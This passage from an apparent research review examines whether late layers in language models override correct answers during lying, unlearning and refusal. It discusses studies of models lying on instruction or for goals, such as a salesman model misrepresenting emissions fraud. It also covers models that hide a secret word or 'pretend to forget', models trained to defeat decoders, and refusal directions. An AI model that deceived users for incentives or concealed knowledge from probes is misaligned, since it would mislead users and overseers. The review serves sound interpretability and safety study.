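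The zeroing experiments come closer to meeting the third condition, but the components they remove probably act before any answer leads at the last position. Pre-emption fits these results better. The instruction redirects the model at the formatting tokens, much as the opinion heads in Chen and colleagues' experiments redirect it towards the user's choice.

A theory of this process has to account for token position as well as depth. A 40-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 40 columns of layers, one for each token, but "the middle layers hold the right answer and the late layers replace it" describes only a single column. To show that the truth came first, one has to show that it was upstream of the lie in the computation, which depends on both the layer and the token. Comparing models by token position also requires care because, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*,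 Llama's header is longer than Gemma's, so the third token from the end plays a different role in each.

### A truth direction that turns around

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, traced the flip that Campbell and colleagues had found through every layer of three smaller models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they computed one truth direction with an honest prompt and another with a lying prompt, each time taking the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. The two directions are roughly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separate. They begin to diverge at around layer 9, become perpendicular, and end up nearly opposite.

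Yang and colleagues' rotation score is the largest drop in cosine similarity between any layer in the first half of the network and any layer in the second half. It ranges from 0 (no rotation) to 2 (complete reversal). They compared each score with the scores they got after shuffling the true and false labels 10,000 times.

| Task | Average rotation score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying on instruction | 1.447 | below 0.0001 |
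| Left or right from another person's viewpoint | 1.402 | below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing on instruction with a wrong opinion | 1.162 | 0.632 |
| Questions the model usually gets wrong | 0.881 | 0.0003 |

The second task involves no dishonesty. The prompt says that Alice and Bob face each other across a table and that a plant is on Alice's left, and the model has to say which side it is on for Bob. The direction that separates left from right rotates to point the other way, just as the truth direction does. Rotation is therefore not specific to lying, and seems to accompany tasks in which the model has to transform a stored answer.

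Yang and colleagues also report rotation in sycophancy, but their test doesn't support it, since more than half of the shuffles produced a drop at least as large. The user's opinion was also always wrong, so true statements came with the opinion "False" and false ones with "True", and some of the apparent reversal could come from those words. The last row was meant as a control without rotation. Its score is the lowest but still larger than shuffled labels would produce.

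When Yang and colleagues copied average head outputs from lying runs into honest runs, a few heads in layers 13 to 15 produced most of the effect. These layers are close to those Huan and colleagues found in the same model. Patching more of the top heads pushed both the answer and the truth direction further towards those of a lying run. Yang and colleagues infer that rotation and lying share a cause, but say they have not shown that rotation produces the lie. Their patches also turn honest runs into lying ones, whereas showing an override would require an intervention that recovers the truth in a lying run.

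### A changed answer or a changed code

A flipped truth direction can look like a correct answer turning into a wrong one. But the flip can also happen without any answer changing. Suppose that at some layer each activation has one part for the fact and another for the answer the model is going to give:

$$h = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,w$$

Here $t$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $s$ is +1 if the model will say "True" and −1 if it will say "False". The directions $u$ and $w$ have length one and are at right angles, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two parts. In an honest run $s = t$, so the difference between true and false statements points along $au + bw$. In a lying run $s = -t$, so it points along $au - bw$. The cosine similarity between these two directions is

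$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

In early layers, before the model has settled on an answer, $b$ is 0 and the similarity is 1. The similarity falls to 0 when $b$ equals $a$, and to −0.8 when $b$ is three times $a$. It falls only because a signal for the coming answer grows beside the signal for the fact, which stays the same, but the result looks like a rotation from parallel to almost opposite. If the similarity starts at 1, an average drop of 1.447 requires the answer signal to be only about 1.6 times as strong as the fact signal. In this example, when the model lies about a true statement, "True" never leads before "False" does, because the answer signal has the same sign from the beginning.

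Jayabahu's experiments show something like this in real models. The prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The code assigning a letter to each value changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by reading the output letter. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it gave rivals false answers on every trial.

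A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals at the final layer. The true bit and the required answer are identical in every ally conversation, so the probe could have learned either, and the low AUROC doesn't necessarily mean that the model had inverted the truth. If the same scores are used to detect the required answer, the AUROC is 1 − 0.006 = 0.994. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, so that the true bit and the required answer no longer always matched, it recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUROC of 1.000. This second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may account for some of the improvement.

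The prompt states the bit, so the second probe could be reading a retained copy of the prompt. To test this, Jayabahu tried a version in which the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. In an instructed Gemma model, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which makes a simple copy less likely. But the models lied less consistently in this version. Pushing the reward-trained Gemma model's activations along the recovered direction also made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so there is little sign that the model uses that direction.

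A flipped truth direction is better evidence of a change in the signal a probe tracks than of the model replacing its answer. None of the rotation or probe results shows "True" leading "False" and then losing that lead when the model lies about a true statement. There may also be no single truth direction to flip, since *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) finds between 20 and nearly 100 directions that encode deception, depending on the model.

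### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In the experiments so far, the model usually needs the truth in order to lie. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, created a different situation by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets. The resulting 96 "quirky" models answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when "Bob" does. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given 25 + 48 = 83, the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob.

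Mallen and colleagues trained truth probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As in Jayabahu's game, a probe could fit the training data by learning either the truth or the model's answer, which Mallen and colleagues acknowledge. In the middle layers, the probes mostly followed the truth. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. On questions harder than any in its training set, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with an untruthful baseline of 0.53 and a truthful ceiling of 0.87.

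In later layers, the Alice-trained probes sometimes followed Bob's answers instead. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes directly on Bob's prompts with the correct labels. At the final layer, these reached an AUROC of about 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for Alice. The truth was still almost as easy to read at the end of the network, which suggests that the late layers changed which signal the Alice-trained probes picked up but did not overwrite the truth.

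Some of these datasets provide better evidence of unused knowledge than instructed lying does. Bob's rule for sums requires the correct sum as a first step, so we would expect to find it in the activations. But his rule for reviews only checks whether the text contains words from a list of positive ones, which the model could do without judging the review as a whole. The best probe still recovered 92% of the gap on the harder reviews, so the model apparently works out the sentiment even though Bob's answer doesn't depend on it. This may partly be because most of the models received a light form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights change. With full fine-tuning, average recovery by the same probing method fell from 76% to 69%.

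Mallen and colleagues did not use the logit lens or remove late components, so they did not test the three conditions for an override. The models could be computing the truth and Bob's answer in parallel, with the name determining early on which one reaches the output.

In a later experiment, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) did find hidden content with the logit lens. They trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the prompt nor the training data, but both the lens and sparse autoencoders could recover it. So a model trained to withhold something may still represent it in a form ready for output. However, this model was concealing a word rather than giving a false answer. Its task was to describe the word, so it didn't have to produce a wrong one in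 its place.

Other researchers have tried to get the model to report its hidden knowledge in words. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model that has access to its internal states. Earlier methods, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, instead train a separate decoder to interpret the activations. Such methods might reveal a truth that the main answer hides, but they don't show whether that truth was ever the leading answer.

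Models with a trained trigger can also make a detector's score misleading. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) tests a detector on a Llama model fine-tuned to behave differently after a visible trigger, such as a greeting. The detector had an AUROC of 0.943 on the fine-tuned model's activations and 0.937 on the original model's activations for the same transcripts. The original model had no trained behaviour to detect, so the text alone can explain the score.

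The name "Bob" could cause the same problem for Mallen and colleagues' anomaly detector, which distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector did worse on datasets where the training had hardly changed Bob's answers, which suggests that it wasn't responding to the name alone. The truth probes are less exposed to this problem, because they compare true and false statements that all come with the name "Bob".

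### Lies that serve a goal

The few mechanistic results on uninstructed lies suggest that these lies partly resemble instructed ones. Yang and colleagues gave models roles and incentives without telling them to lie. In one example, a model playing a Volkswagen salesman, told to do whatever it takes to make a sale, says that a rigged emissions test was an accident. The truth directions rotated in these runs too. Yang and colleagues also trained classifiers to distinguish honest runs from lying ones using the path of the activations across layers.

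| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on instructed lies | Accuracy on goal-driven lies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 90% | 68% |
| Goal-driven lies | 76% | 82% |

Guessing would give about 33%, so something carries over between the two kinds of lie, but with a clear loss. It might be the coming answer rather than the decision to deceive, since the answer signal alone can produce a rotation. In a second set of prompts, a legal assistant earns a reward if the client buys the more expensive service, although the cheaper one suits the client better. Both facts are in the prompt, so the model can lie without recalling anything, much as Jayabahu's models only had to read the secret bit.

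Huan and colleagues tested the connection between instructed lying and goal-driven dishonesty by changing activations. They derived a direction from pairs of prompts that ask for a lie or for the truth, and applied it to a sales agent whose only stated aim was to sell. Pushing towards honesty made the agent more honest and usually reduced its sales, but by less than changing the prompt to get the same honesty. An instructed-lying direction therefore has some influence on goal-driven dishonesty. Judging how specific that influence is requires a comparison with random directions, because *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that random directions alone changed a judge's deception scores for instructed fabrications by up to 14.3 points.

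Jayabahu's comparison of reward-trained and instructed liars shows that a difference in behaviour can look like a difference in mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained truth probe scored 0.000 on the reward-trained model and at least 0.985 on the instructed one, suggesting that only the reward-trained model had inverted the truth. But the instructed model also lied less reliably. In other model families, Jayabahu could match pairs that always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, and the difference at the answer position disappeared. Jayabahu treats this as a failure to reproduce the difference, not as proof that the two mechanisms are the same.

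A more direct test would be to remove the 12 heads that Huan and colleagues identified using instructed lies and see whether the sales agent becomes honest. If it did, lens readings at the formatting tokens and the last position could show whether the honest answer had been leading before those heads acted. If it kept lying, the decision to deceive for a goal would probably depend on other components, and studies of instructed lies would do little to explain it.

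## Unlearned knowledge that remains in the hidden layers

After unlearning, a language model often retains information about facts it no longer states. This retention alone isn't an override, because the correct answer may never become the top prediction in any layer. The lens readings closest to an override come from a model that learned to say "forgot" on cue. With other methods, whether the correct answer still forms in the hidden layers seems to depend mostly on which layers the training changes.

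### What each family of methods changes

Most unlearning methods continue to train a finished model on two sets of text: a forget set with the knowledge to remove, and a retain set with knowledge to keep. Huu-Tien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write the combined loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha_f\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha_r\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where the two weights $\alpha_f$ and $\alpha_r$ set the balance. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss and in the layers they update.

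Output-level methods define the forget loss on the model's output. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the known answers less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers their probability relative to a frozen copy of the original model, while SimNPO drops the copy and adjusts for answer length. Researchers can also train a model to reply that it forgot. Training could reduce any of these losses by lowering the answer's logit in the last few layers. The logit lens would then show the answer becoming more probable in the middle layers and less probable near the output, as in an override. But training usually updates every layer, so it may also disrupt the answer in earlier layers.

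Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a middle layer $\ell$ instead. It minimises

$$\big\|h^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|h^{(\ell)}_{\text{new}}(x_r) - h^{(\ell)}_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

where $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets, $u$ is a fixed random direction, $c$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ is a weight. The first term pushes activations on the forget set towards noise, and the second keeps all other activations where they were. If this works, the correct answer should never take the lead after layer $\ell$, so there would be nothing for later layers to override.

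Unlearned knowledge may remain in the edited layer. Huu-Tien and colleagues test an unlearning variant whose training target is the old activation plus a scaled random vector, $h_{\text{old}} + c\,u$. Subtracting $c\,u$ from this target would recover $h_{\text{old}}$. Later layers normalise their input, so a large random part shrinks everything else that reaches them. In Zephyr-7B, this variant lowered accuracy on WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous knowledge, from 54.4% to 25.6%, which is about chance. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. A model can therefore perform at chance even though its training target preserved the knowledge in the edited layer.

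A third approach updates only the components that seem responsible for a fact. If those components look up the fact, it should no longer appear in the layers that follow, but if they only turn a retrieved fact into an answer, it should still be readable in earlier layers.

### A model that learns to say "forgot"

In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral models to forget on cue. Each prompt contains the knowledge to be forgotten, enclosed between two special markers, followed by a question. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the model should output "forgot" if the markers enclose "Paris" but answer normally if they enclose "Japan". On new questions about real authors, Llama-2-7B output "forgot" in 85.0% of the cases where it should have, and answered 80.0% of the other questions correctly.

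In the Eiffel Tower example, the logit lens shows "Paris" at the second-to-last token of the prompt, whichever word the markers enclose. The "Japan" version of the prompt doesn't contain "Paris", so the answer isn't just copied from the prompt. At the last token, "forgot" appears only in the final layer. Takashiro and colleagues conclude that the model forms the correct answer, keeps it through the layers and only "pretends to forget".

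This is the clearest report of a late decision in unlearning, but it doesn't establish an override. On average, for questions about world facts, the correct answer appears in the final layer at the second-to-last token. This "Paris", like Huan and colleagues' "Canberra" reading, comes too late in the network to be the answer that "forgot" replaced. An earlier, unreadable form of "Paris" could still have reached the last token.

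A second measure counts the layers in which the correct answer is the lens's top token. On the author questions, its average was between 0.02 and 0.06 for models trained in all their layers, and the highest average on any dataset was 0.42. If these scores are counts, the answer leads in less than half a layer per question on average, even at 0.42. If they are fractions of the models' 32 layers, the answer still leads in at most two layers on average on the author questions. Neither reading fits an answer that forms in the middle layers and persists to the end.

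Takashiro and colleagues also tried training only the last layer of Llama-2-7B. On world facts, the model output "forgot" in 99.1% of the cases where it should have, but answered only 5.1% of the other questions correctly. With light fine-tuning throughout the network, the figures were 85.5% and 44.4%. The last layer can therefore block answers on its own, but it does so almost indiscriminately. Selective forgetting probably needs earlier layers to detect which questions to block, and detecting them early could keep the model from computing the answer at all. Ablating late components in the selective model would help to show whether this happens, but the study didn't do this.

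### Editing the place where a fact is looked up

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) compared edits to different components. The researchers used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and facts about which of three sports an athlete plays. They trained each model to name a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes.

One method, output tracing, selected the components with the largest measured effect on the answer. The other selected the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at naming the sport rises fastest, since the model seems to look up the fact there.

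Guo and colleagues then trained new probes only on athletes whose sports they had not edited and tested the probes on the edited athletes, which rules out simple memorisation. After output-traced edits, the probes still identified the original sport almost 100% of the time in the early layers. After edits to the lookup layers, they identified it much less often, and their predictions shifted steadily towards the new sport.

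The researchers also retrained the edited models on half of the original facts and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63% of those held-out facts after output-traced edits, but only about 20% after lookup edits.

Edits to components found by tracing the model's output seem to leave the fact in place and change how the model turns it into an answer. This resembles an override more than most unlearning results do. But a probe can detect an athlete's sport before any sport becomes the top next-word prediction, so the original answer may never have been the top prediction.

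### Unlearning at shallow, middle and deep layers

Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, tested how the depth of the edited layer affects unlearning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in seven languages, then used RMU to remove high-school chemistry while keeping history and law, changing only one layer in each run. The unlearning data were in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so results in German show whether the effects carry over to another language.

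| Edited layer (of 32) | Chemistry, English | History and law, English | History and law, German |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 84% | 58% |
| 2 | 2% | 63% | 1% |
| 4 | 2% | 75% | 35% |
| 9 | 2% | 77% | 49% |
| 16 | 0% | 79% | 56% |
| 30 | 86% | 84% | 58% |

The edit at layer 2 damaged the model's general abilities, especially in German. Edits at layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry answers with much less damage. The edit at layer 30 had no effect.

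Li and colleagues also used the logit lens to measure the probability of the correct chemistry answer in intermediate layers. In English, it was 29.39% before unlearning and 29.42% after the edit at layer 30. That edit left the hidden answer intact, and the model still gave it, so there was no override. After middle-layer edits, the probability fell to about 1.5%. These edits stopped the answer from forming in a way the lens could read, so they disrupted it before late layers could overwrite it.

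Li and colleagues take the middle-layer result to mean that RMU removed the knowledge. The lens can't establish that, because RMU may have moved the knowledge into directions that the output matrix doesn't read. The accuracies are also suspiciously low. The base model scored 12% on the English chemistry questions before fine-tuning, and the score after unlearning was 0–2%. RMU may have disrupted the model's general ability to answer chemistry questions.

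The depth of the edited layer also mattered for SimNPO, an output-level method. Before unlearning, average chemistry accuracy across the seven languages was about 75%. SimNPO reduced it to 0% when it could change only layer 9, but only to 68.9% when it could change only layer 30. The layers a method can change therefore predict its effects better than the type of loss does. The contrast was weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, where RMU left accuracy at 15.8% after a middle-layer edit and 33.7% after a deep one.

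### Decoders trained on the hidden layers

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate decoder for each layer of an unlearned model to look for knowledge that a lens or a linear probe might miss. Each decoder starts as a copy of the output matrix and learns to generate the forgotten answers from its layer's activations. The paper trains the decoders on 80% of the forget set and tests them on the other 20%.

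The experiments used three benchmarks: TOFU, which contains questions about invented authors; MUSE-News, which tests memory of news articles; and the biology part of WMDP. On TOFU, decoders recovered more from the hidden layers than appeared in the model's output for almost every method. On MUSE-News, NPO reduced the score for reproducing articles word for word from 56.3 to 0.3, yet decoders still recovered a considerable amount of text from several layers. For one question, the NPO model answered 2004, while a decoder three layers before the end produced the correct answer, 2005.

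The trained decoders recovered substantially more knowledge from the hidden layers after RMU than after SimNPO or NPO. RMU had seemed the most effective of the three on the original WMDP multiple-choice questions, where its accuracy was 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. Earlier linear probes had also found little hidden knowledge after RMU. The decoder results would make sense if RMU mostly moves knowledge to where the rest of the network can't use it.

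Many of the unlearned models still output much of the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, so it is hardly surprising that their hidden layers contain it. On MUSE-News questions about the content of the articles, the original model scored 63.7 and the models unlearned with existing methods scored 38.7 to 53.4. On TOFU, the score fell from 26.7 to between 15.6 and 22.4.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also prove that a model can hold knowledge that never affects its output. Suppose that moving the final hidden state along some direction adds the same amount $\lambda$ to every logit $l_i$. The probabilities don't change, because the extra factor cancels:

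$$\frac{e^{l_i+\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{l_j+\lambda}} = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

Knowledge stored along that direction has no effect on the output, but a new decoder could read it. The logit lens would miss it because it uses the same output matrix. An answer stored only this way could never rank first when decoded with that matrix, so the proof describes knowledge that is hidden without later layers overriding it.

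Reisizadeh and colleagues then trained models to make such decoders fail. On MUSE-News, after retraining on a small part of the forget set, their model had a word-for-word score of 26.8, compared with between 39.5 and 78.9 for the other methods. Its score before retraining was 0.9, so it could still quickly relearn to reproduce some of the text.

### What a successful decoder shows

A trained decoder may have learned the answers itself, in which case its success is not evidence that the model knows them. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which eight small models each memorised one secret, such as a number or a name. Unlearning stopped four of them from producing their secrets. A probe scored a perfect 1.000 on all eight, including one model that still gave its secret a probability of 0.995 and another in which the probability had fallen to 0.008. The paper calls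 the probe "saturated by construction", because each model has only one memorised example for the probe to recognise.

Testing on held-out facts helps only if the answers can't be inferred from the training facts. The TOFU forget set has 400 questions about 20 authors. If a random split puts some questions about an author in the training set and others in the test set, a decoder could learn the author's country from one question and use it to answer another. Holding out all the questions about an author would be a stricter test. This is less of a problem for Guo and colleagues' probes, because one athlete's sport reveals little about another's.

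An unlearned model is best compared with one that never saw the data. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) did this for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They trained ten reference networks without one class, then scored other networks from 0 to 1 on how similar their hidden representations of that class were to those of the reference networks. Another network trained without the class scored 0.80, while one unlearned with a method called SCRUB scored 0.52, although neither ever identified the class correctly. The original network scored 0.58 before unlearning, so by this measure SCRUB had not made it more like a network that never saw the class.

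In *Forgetting by Rewriting*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning should not aim for a probe score of zero. A probe can find the forgotten class even in a network that never saw it, because the class resembles others that the network knows. They recommend training several networks without the forgotten data and comparing the unlearned network with them at every layer. A score above the range of these networks suggests that information remains, and a score below it suggests that unlearning removed too much. The same comparison works for relearning. In one experiment, they hid a planted behaviour in an image classifier by editing its last layer. Brief further training brought the behaviour back but had almost no effect on a network that had never learned it.

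In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) built a similar control for language models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on only the facts to keep. The second copy still predicted 61% of the answer tokens in the forget set, presumably because many were ordinary words that followed from the context. When the researchers replaced the second copy's hidden state at the last position with the first copy's, accuracy rose to 100%. The second copy's later layers had never been trained on these facts, so the transferred state must have carried the missing information.

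This transfer works like a decoder that can't have learned the answers. Kim and colleagues used it on a model before unlearning to find the layer from which a transferred state reliably produces the answer. That layer varied widely between questions, so a lens curve averaged over questions could hide both early and late answers. The logit lens located the layer more accurately than the tuned lens, which may predict an answer before the model has finished forming it. Transferring states from unlearned models would test what they retain better than training a new decoder would, although a transfer near the last layer would mostly copy the output.

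Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that for any network, one can build another that has identical outputs and contains all the hidden features of the original, connected to the output with weights of zero. They use this to show that no test of outputs can prove forgetting. But the same construction shows that a probe can recover information the network never uses.

### Suppressed knowledge in activation geometry

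In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) tried to detect knowledge without training a decoder on the answers. They argue that it is too expensive to build a model that provably never saw a given piece of knowledge from ordinary training text, so they instead compared questions about Harry Potter, which most models know, with TOFU questions about fictional authors.

For each question, Peleg and colleagues subtracted the activation for an anonymised version from that for the original. These differences should point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and scatter otherwise. They averaged the differences in ten batches and scaled each average to length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it is 0 for identical directions and 2 for perpendicular ones. In all ten models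 they tested, the TOFU differences were more scattered, by an average of 1.20.

Knowledge may not explain all of this gap. The Harry Potter questions are about one fictional world, while the TOFU questions are about separate authors, so some of the scatter could come from the variety of subjects.

Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models. In Llama-3-8B, gradient ascent reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones to zero but left the geometry almost unchanged. RMU changed the geometry more but did not make the subject look unknown. The gradient ascent result supports the view that this method can stop a model from giving correct answers while leaving much of its internal representation of a subject intact. It doesn't show that any particular answer still ranks first in the middle layers, because the measure describes a whole set of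 questions.

The geometry also does not reliably indicate how easily someone could recover the knowledge. Greater scatter went with less recovery when the researchers put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51), but with more recovery for two other methods, using related measures of scatter (+0.45 and +0.48).

### Override, earlier damage or removal

None of these experiments meets all three conditions for an override. Training a model to say "forgot" comes closest, because "forgot" emerges so late in the network, and output-traced edits are another plausible case. Gradient ascent and NPO can also leave knowledge in the model, but the decoder and geometry results don't show the correct answer ranking first at one layer and then lower at a later one.

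Applying RMU to early or middle layers damages the answer before it reaches a form the model can output. The decoder results suggest that some of the knowledge survives, but it is hard to tell how much without a comparison model.

Edits to the lookup layers come closer to removing the knowledge, as does Kim and colleagues' method. For each question, the method finds the layer from which the correct token consistently ranks first in the logit lens, then trains the hidden state there to be perpendicular to that token's output vector. Their main score is the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model's outputs with those of the model that never saw the data, so a higher score means the two are harder to tell apart. For forgetting 5% of TOFU on Llama-3.1-8B, their method scored 0.89, compared with 0.24 for NPO and 0.14 for RMU. But its score fell to 0.30 when the researchers stored the weights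 at low precision, so the change may be fragile.

Retraining without the data is the only method that removes its influence by design. Bhattacharjee and colleagues matched the results of retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletion requests they tested, but only in image models whose trainable weights come from exact formulas. They know of no low-compute equivalent for networks trained by gradient descent, including language models.

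## Refusal

Refusal is the hardest of the four behaviours to fit into the overwriting hypothesis, because a refusal need not contradict anything the model represents as true. When a model names Melbourne as the capital of Australia, it gives a wrong answer in place of the right one, but when it replies "I can't help with that" to a question about a toxin, it makes no claim about the toxin, so there may be no correct answer to overwrite.

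The usual tools also have less to measure in refusal, because a lens at the last position of the prompt shows only candidates for the first token of the reply. When Epifantsev and colleagues put open-ended questions about hazardous topics to Llama-3.1-8B, 99.5% of its refusals began with "I", compared with 1.7% of its other replies, which most often began with "The" or "To". A lens plot could show "I" overtaking "The" in the late layers. This would be evidence that the model had switched from answering to refusing, but not that it had formed the content of an answer, because "The" contains none of that content.

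Which output counts as correct depends on why the model refuses. In a safety refusal, the model declines because answering could cause harm. Its developers want it to refuse, so an override would arguably replace the refusal with an answer. In political censorship, the model avoids or misstates facts that it may well have learned, so an override would replace the correct answer with an evasion or a false statement. When the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or the question has no answer, the truthful response is to say so, and an override would replace that response with an invented answer.

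### The refusal direction

Much research on safety refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Its refusal direction is the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) summarises the findings that followed: weakening this direction reduces refusals of harmful requests, and strengthening it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore helps control whether the model refuses. But it could do so before, during or after the model forms an answer, so its existence isn't evidence of an override.

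Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 kinds of request, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Refusals based on safety or content policy formed one cluster, and refusals due to missing abilities or information formed another.

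Strengthening any of the 11 directions made the models refuse both harmful and harmless prompts more often. The directions differed mostly in how they changed the wording of the refusals. One led the model to stress that it isn't human, while others led it to mention the law or potential harm. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core, with extra features for particular styles and topics. The steering results are weaker support for this than they look, because at the strengths in the main comparison the models refused more than 90% of harmless prompts in 28 of 33 cases, which leaves little room for the directions to differ. A better sign of separate components is that weakening the safety direction left roughly 30–50% of non-safety refusals in place.

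### When refusal forms

Epifantsev and colleagues compared the timing of refusals and answers on the WMDP questions about hazardous knowledge. They asked each question in its original multiple-choice format and again without the options. They asked Llama-3.1-8B each open-ended version ten times and Qwen3-8B eight times, and sorted the questions by how often the model refused. Then they used a tuned lens to track the first token of a refusal and the letter of the correct answer.

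| What they measured | Layers in Llama-3.1-8B | Layers in Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal token becomes more probable (open-ended) | 11–25 | 16–35 |
| Correct letter becomes more probable (multiple choice) | 15–18 | 22–25 |
| Refusal direction is clearest | 11 | 16 |

On open-ended questions, the refusal token gained probability gradually across layers, and it gained more on questions that the model usually refused. In both models, this increase began several layers before the layer where an answer letter appears in the multiple-choice format. If refusal replaced an answer that had already formed, we would expect the increase to begin after that layer. The comparison is indirect because the two formats use different prompts, and a lens trained only on open-ended prompts may show refusal forming earlier than it does.

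With multiple-choice questions, the refusal token stayed near zero at every layer, even on questions that the model refused most of the time in open-ended form. The answer letter therefore didn't overtake a leading refusal. The activations fit this account. In Llama's layer 11, often-refused questions had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction in open-ended form, but less than 0.04 with options, close to the 0.03 or so for harmless prompts. Qwen showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Epifantsev and colleagues trace most of the effect to the demand for a single letter, so this demand seems to prevent refusal from forming.

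They also tested whether the answer letter suppresses refusal. In Llama, they removed the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. On questions that the model usually refused, the correct letter's probability fell from about 0.77 to about 0.65, while the refusal token's rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Removing random heads from the same layers changed little. This suggests some competition between the two, but refusal gained only about a third of what the correct letter lost, and the letter remained far more likely. The heads are in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter first becomes readable, so they can't explain why refusal failed to form earlier. In Qwen, removing the equivalent heads did not bring refusal back.

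Llama and Qwen answered the multiple-choice versions of questions about as accurately whether or not they tended to refuse the open-ended versions, so they evidently have much of the knowledge they decline to give. But this evidence again comes from a different prompt, so it doesn't show that the answer forms during a refusal.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical sign that models settle on refusing early in the reply, if not before it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the residual stream at the prompt's last token to estimate whether the model would refuse. It was reliable enough to replace a short trial generation for many prompts. Because the classifier reads one selected layer, it shows that a decision exists before the first output token but provides little evidence about the depth at which the model makes it.

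### Reasoning models that start with "Okay"

If refusal worked like the other proposed overrides, late layers would replace a helpful reply with a refusal. In models that reason in writing, late layers seem to do the reverse. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, studied Llama and Qwen models trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, and compared them with ordinary assistant models from the same families. (This is a different team from the one that traced the rotating truth direction.)

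When the reasoning models received harmful requests, the logit lens showed "Okay" and "Alright" rising towards the top of the token ranking in the deep layers at the start of the response, while typical refusal openings such as "I" and "Sorry" fell. In the reported example, "okay" and "Okay" each had a probability of 0.31 at layer 30. By layer 32, the probability was 0.55 for "Okay", 0.45 for "Alright" and near zero for "I".

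Yang and colleagues describe this as late layers overriding safety representations. But they don't report that a refusal token ranked first at any layer, and a token can drop in the ranking without ever having been first. "Okay" isn't a decision to comply either, because the same change occurred in runs that ended in a refusal. These models nearly always open their reasoning with such a word, so the late change may have more to do with format than with safety. Huan and colleagues saw similar last-layer switches to formatting tokens in both lies and truthful answers.

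A second measurement gives the safety interpretation more support. Yang and colleagues scored how strongly the activations pointed along refusal directions from the ordinary assistant models. While reading a harmful request, the reasoning models partly resembled their assistant counterparts, but their scores dropped sharply at the first token of the reply. Relative to the size of the scores, the gap between the paired models widened by 189% for the 8B Llama pair, 100% for the 14B Qwen pair and 20% for the 7B Qwen pair. Yet the 7B Qwen reasoning model gave harmful responses more often than the 8B Llama one (49.2% against 37.4% on the same benchmark), so the size of the drop doesn't predict safety very well. The Llama-based model's score also fell on harmless requests.

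Starting the reply with the word "Safety" reduced harmful responses from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama-based model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B Qwen-based one. The opening of the reply clearly has a strong influence on whether these models refuse. But the added word is a new cue, so its success doesn't show that a refusal had formed and was then overtaken. Removing the late components that favour "Okay" would test this more directly.

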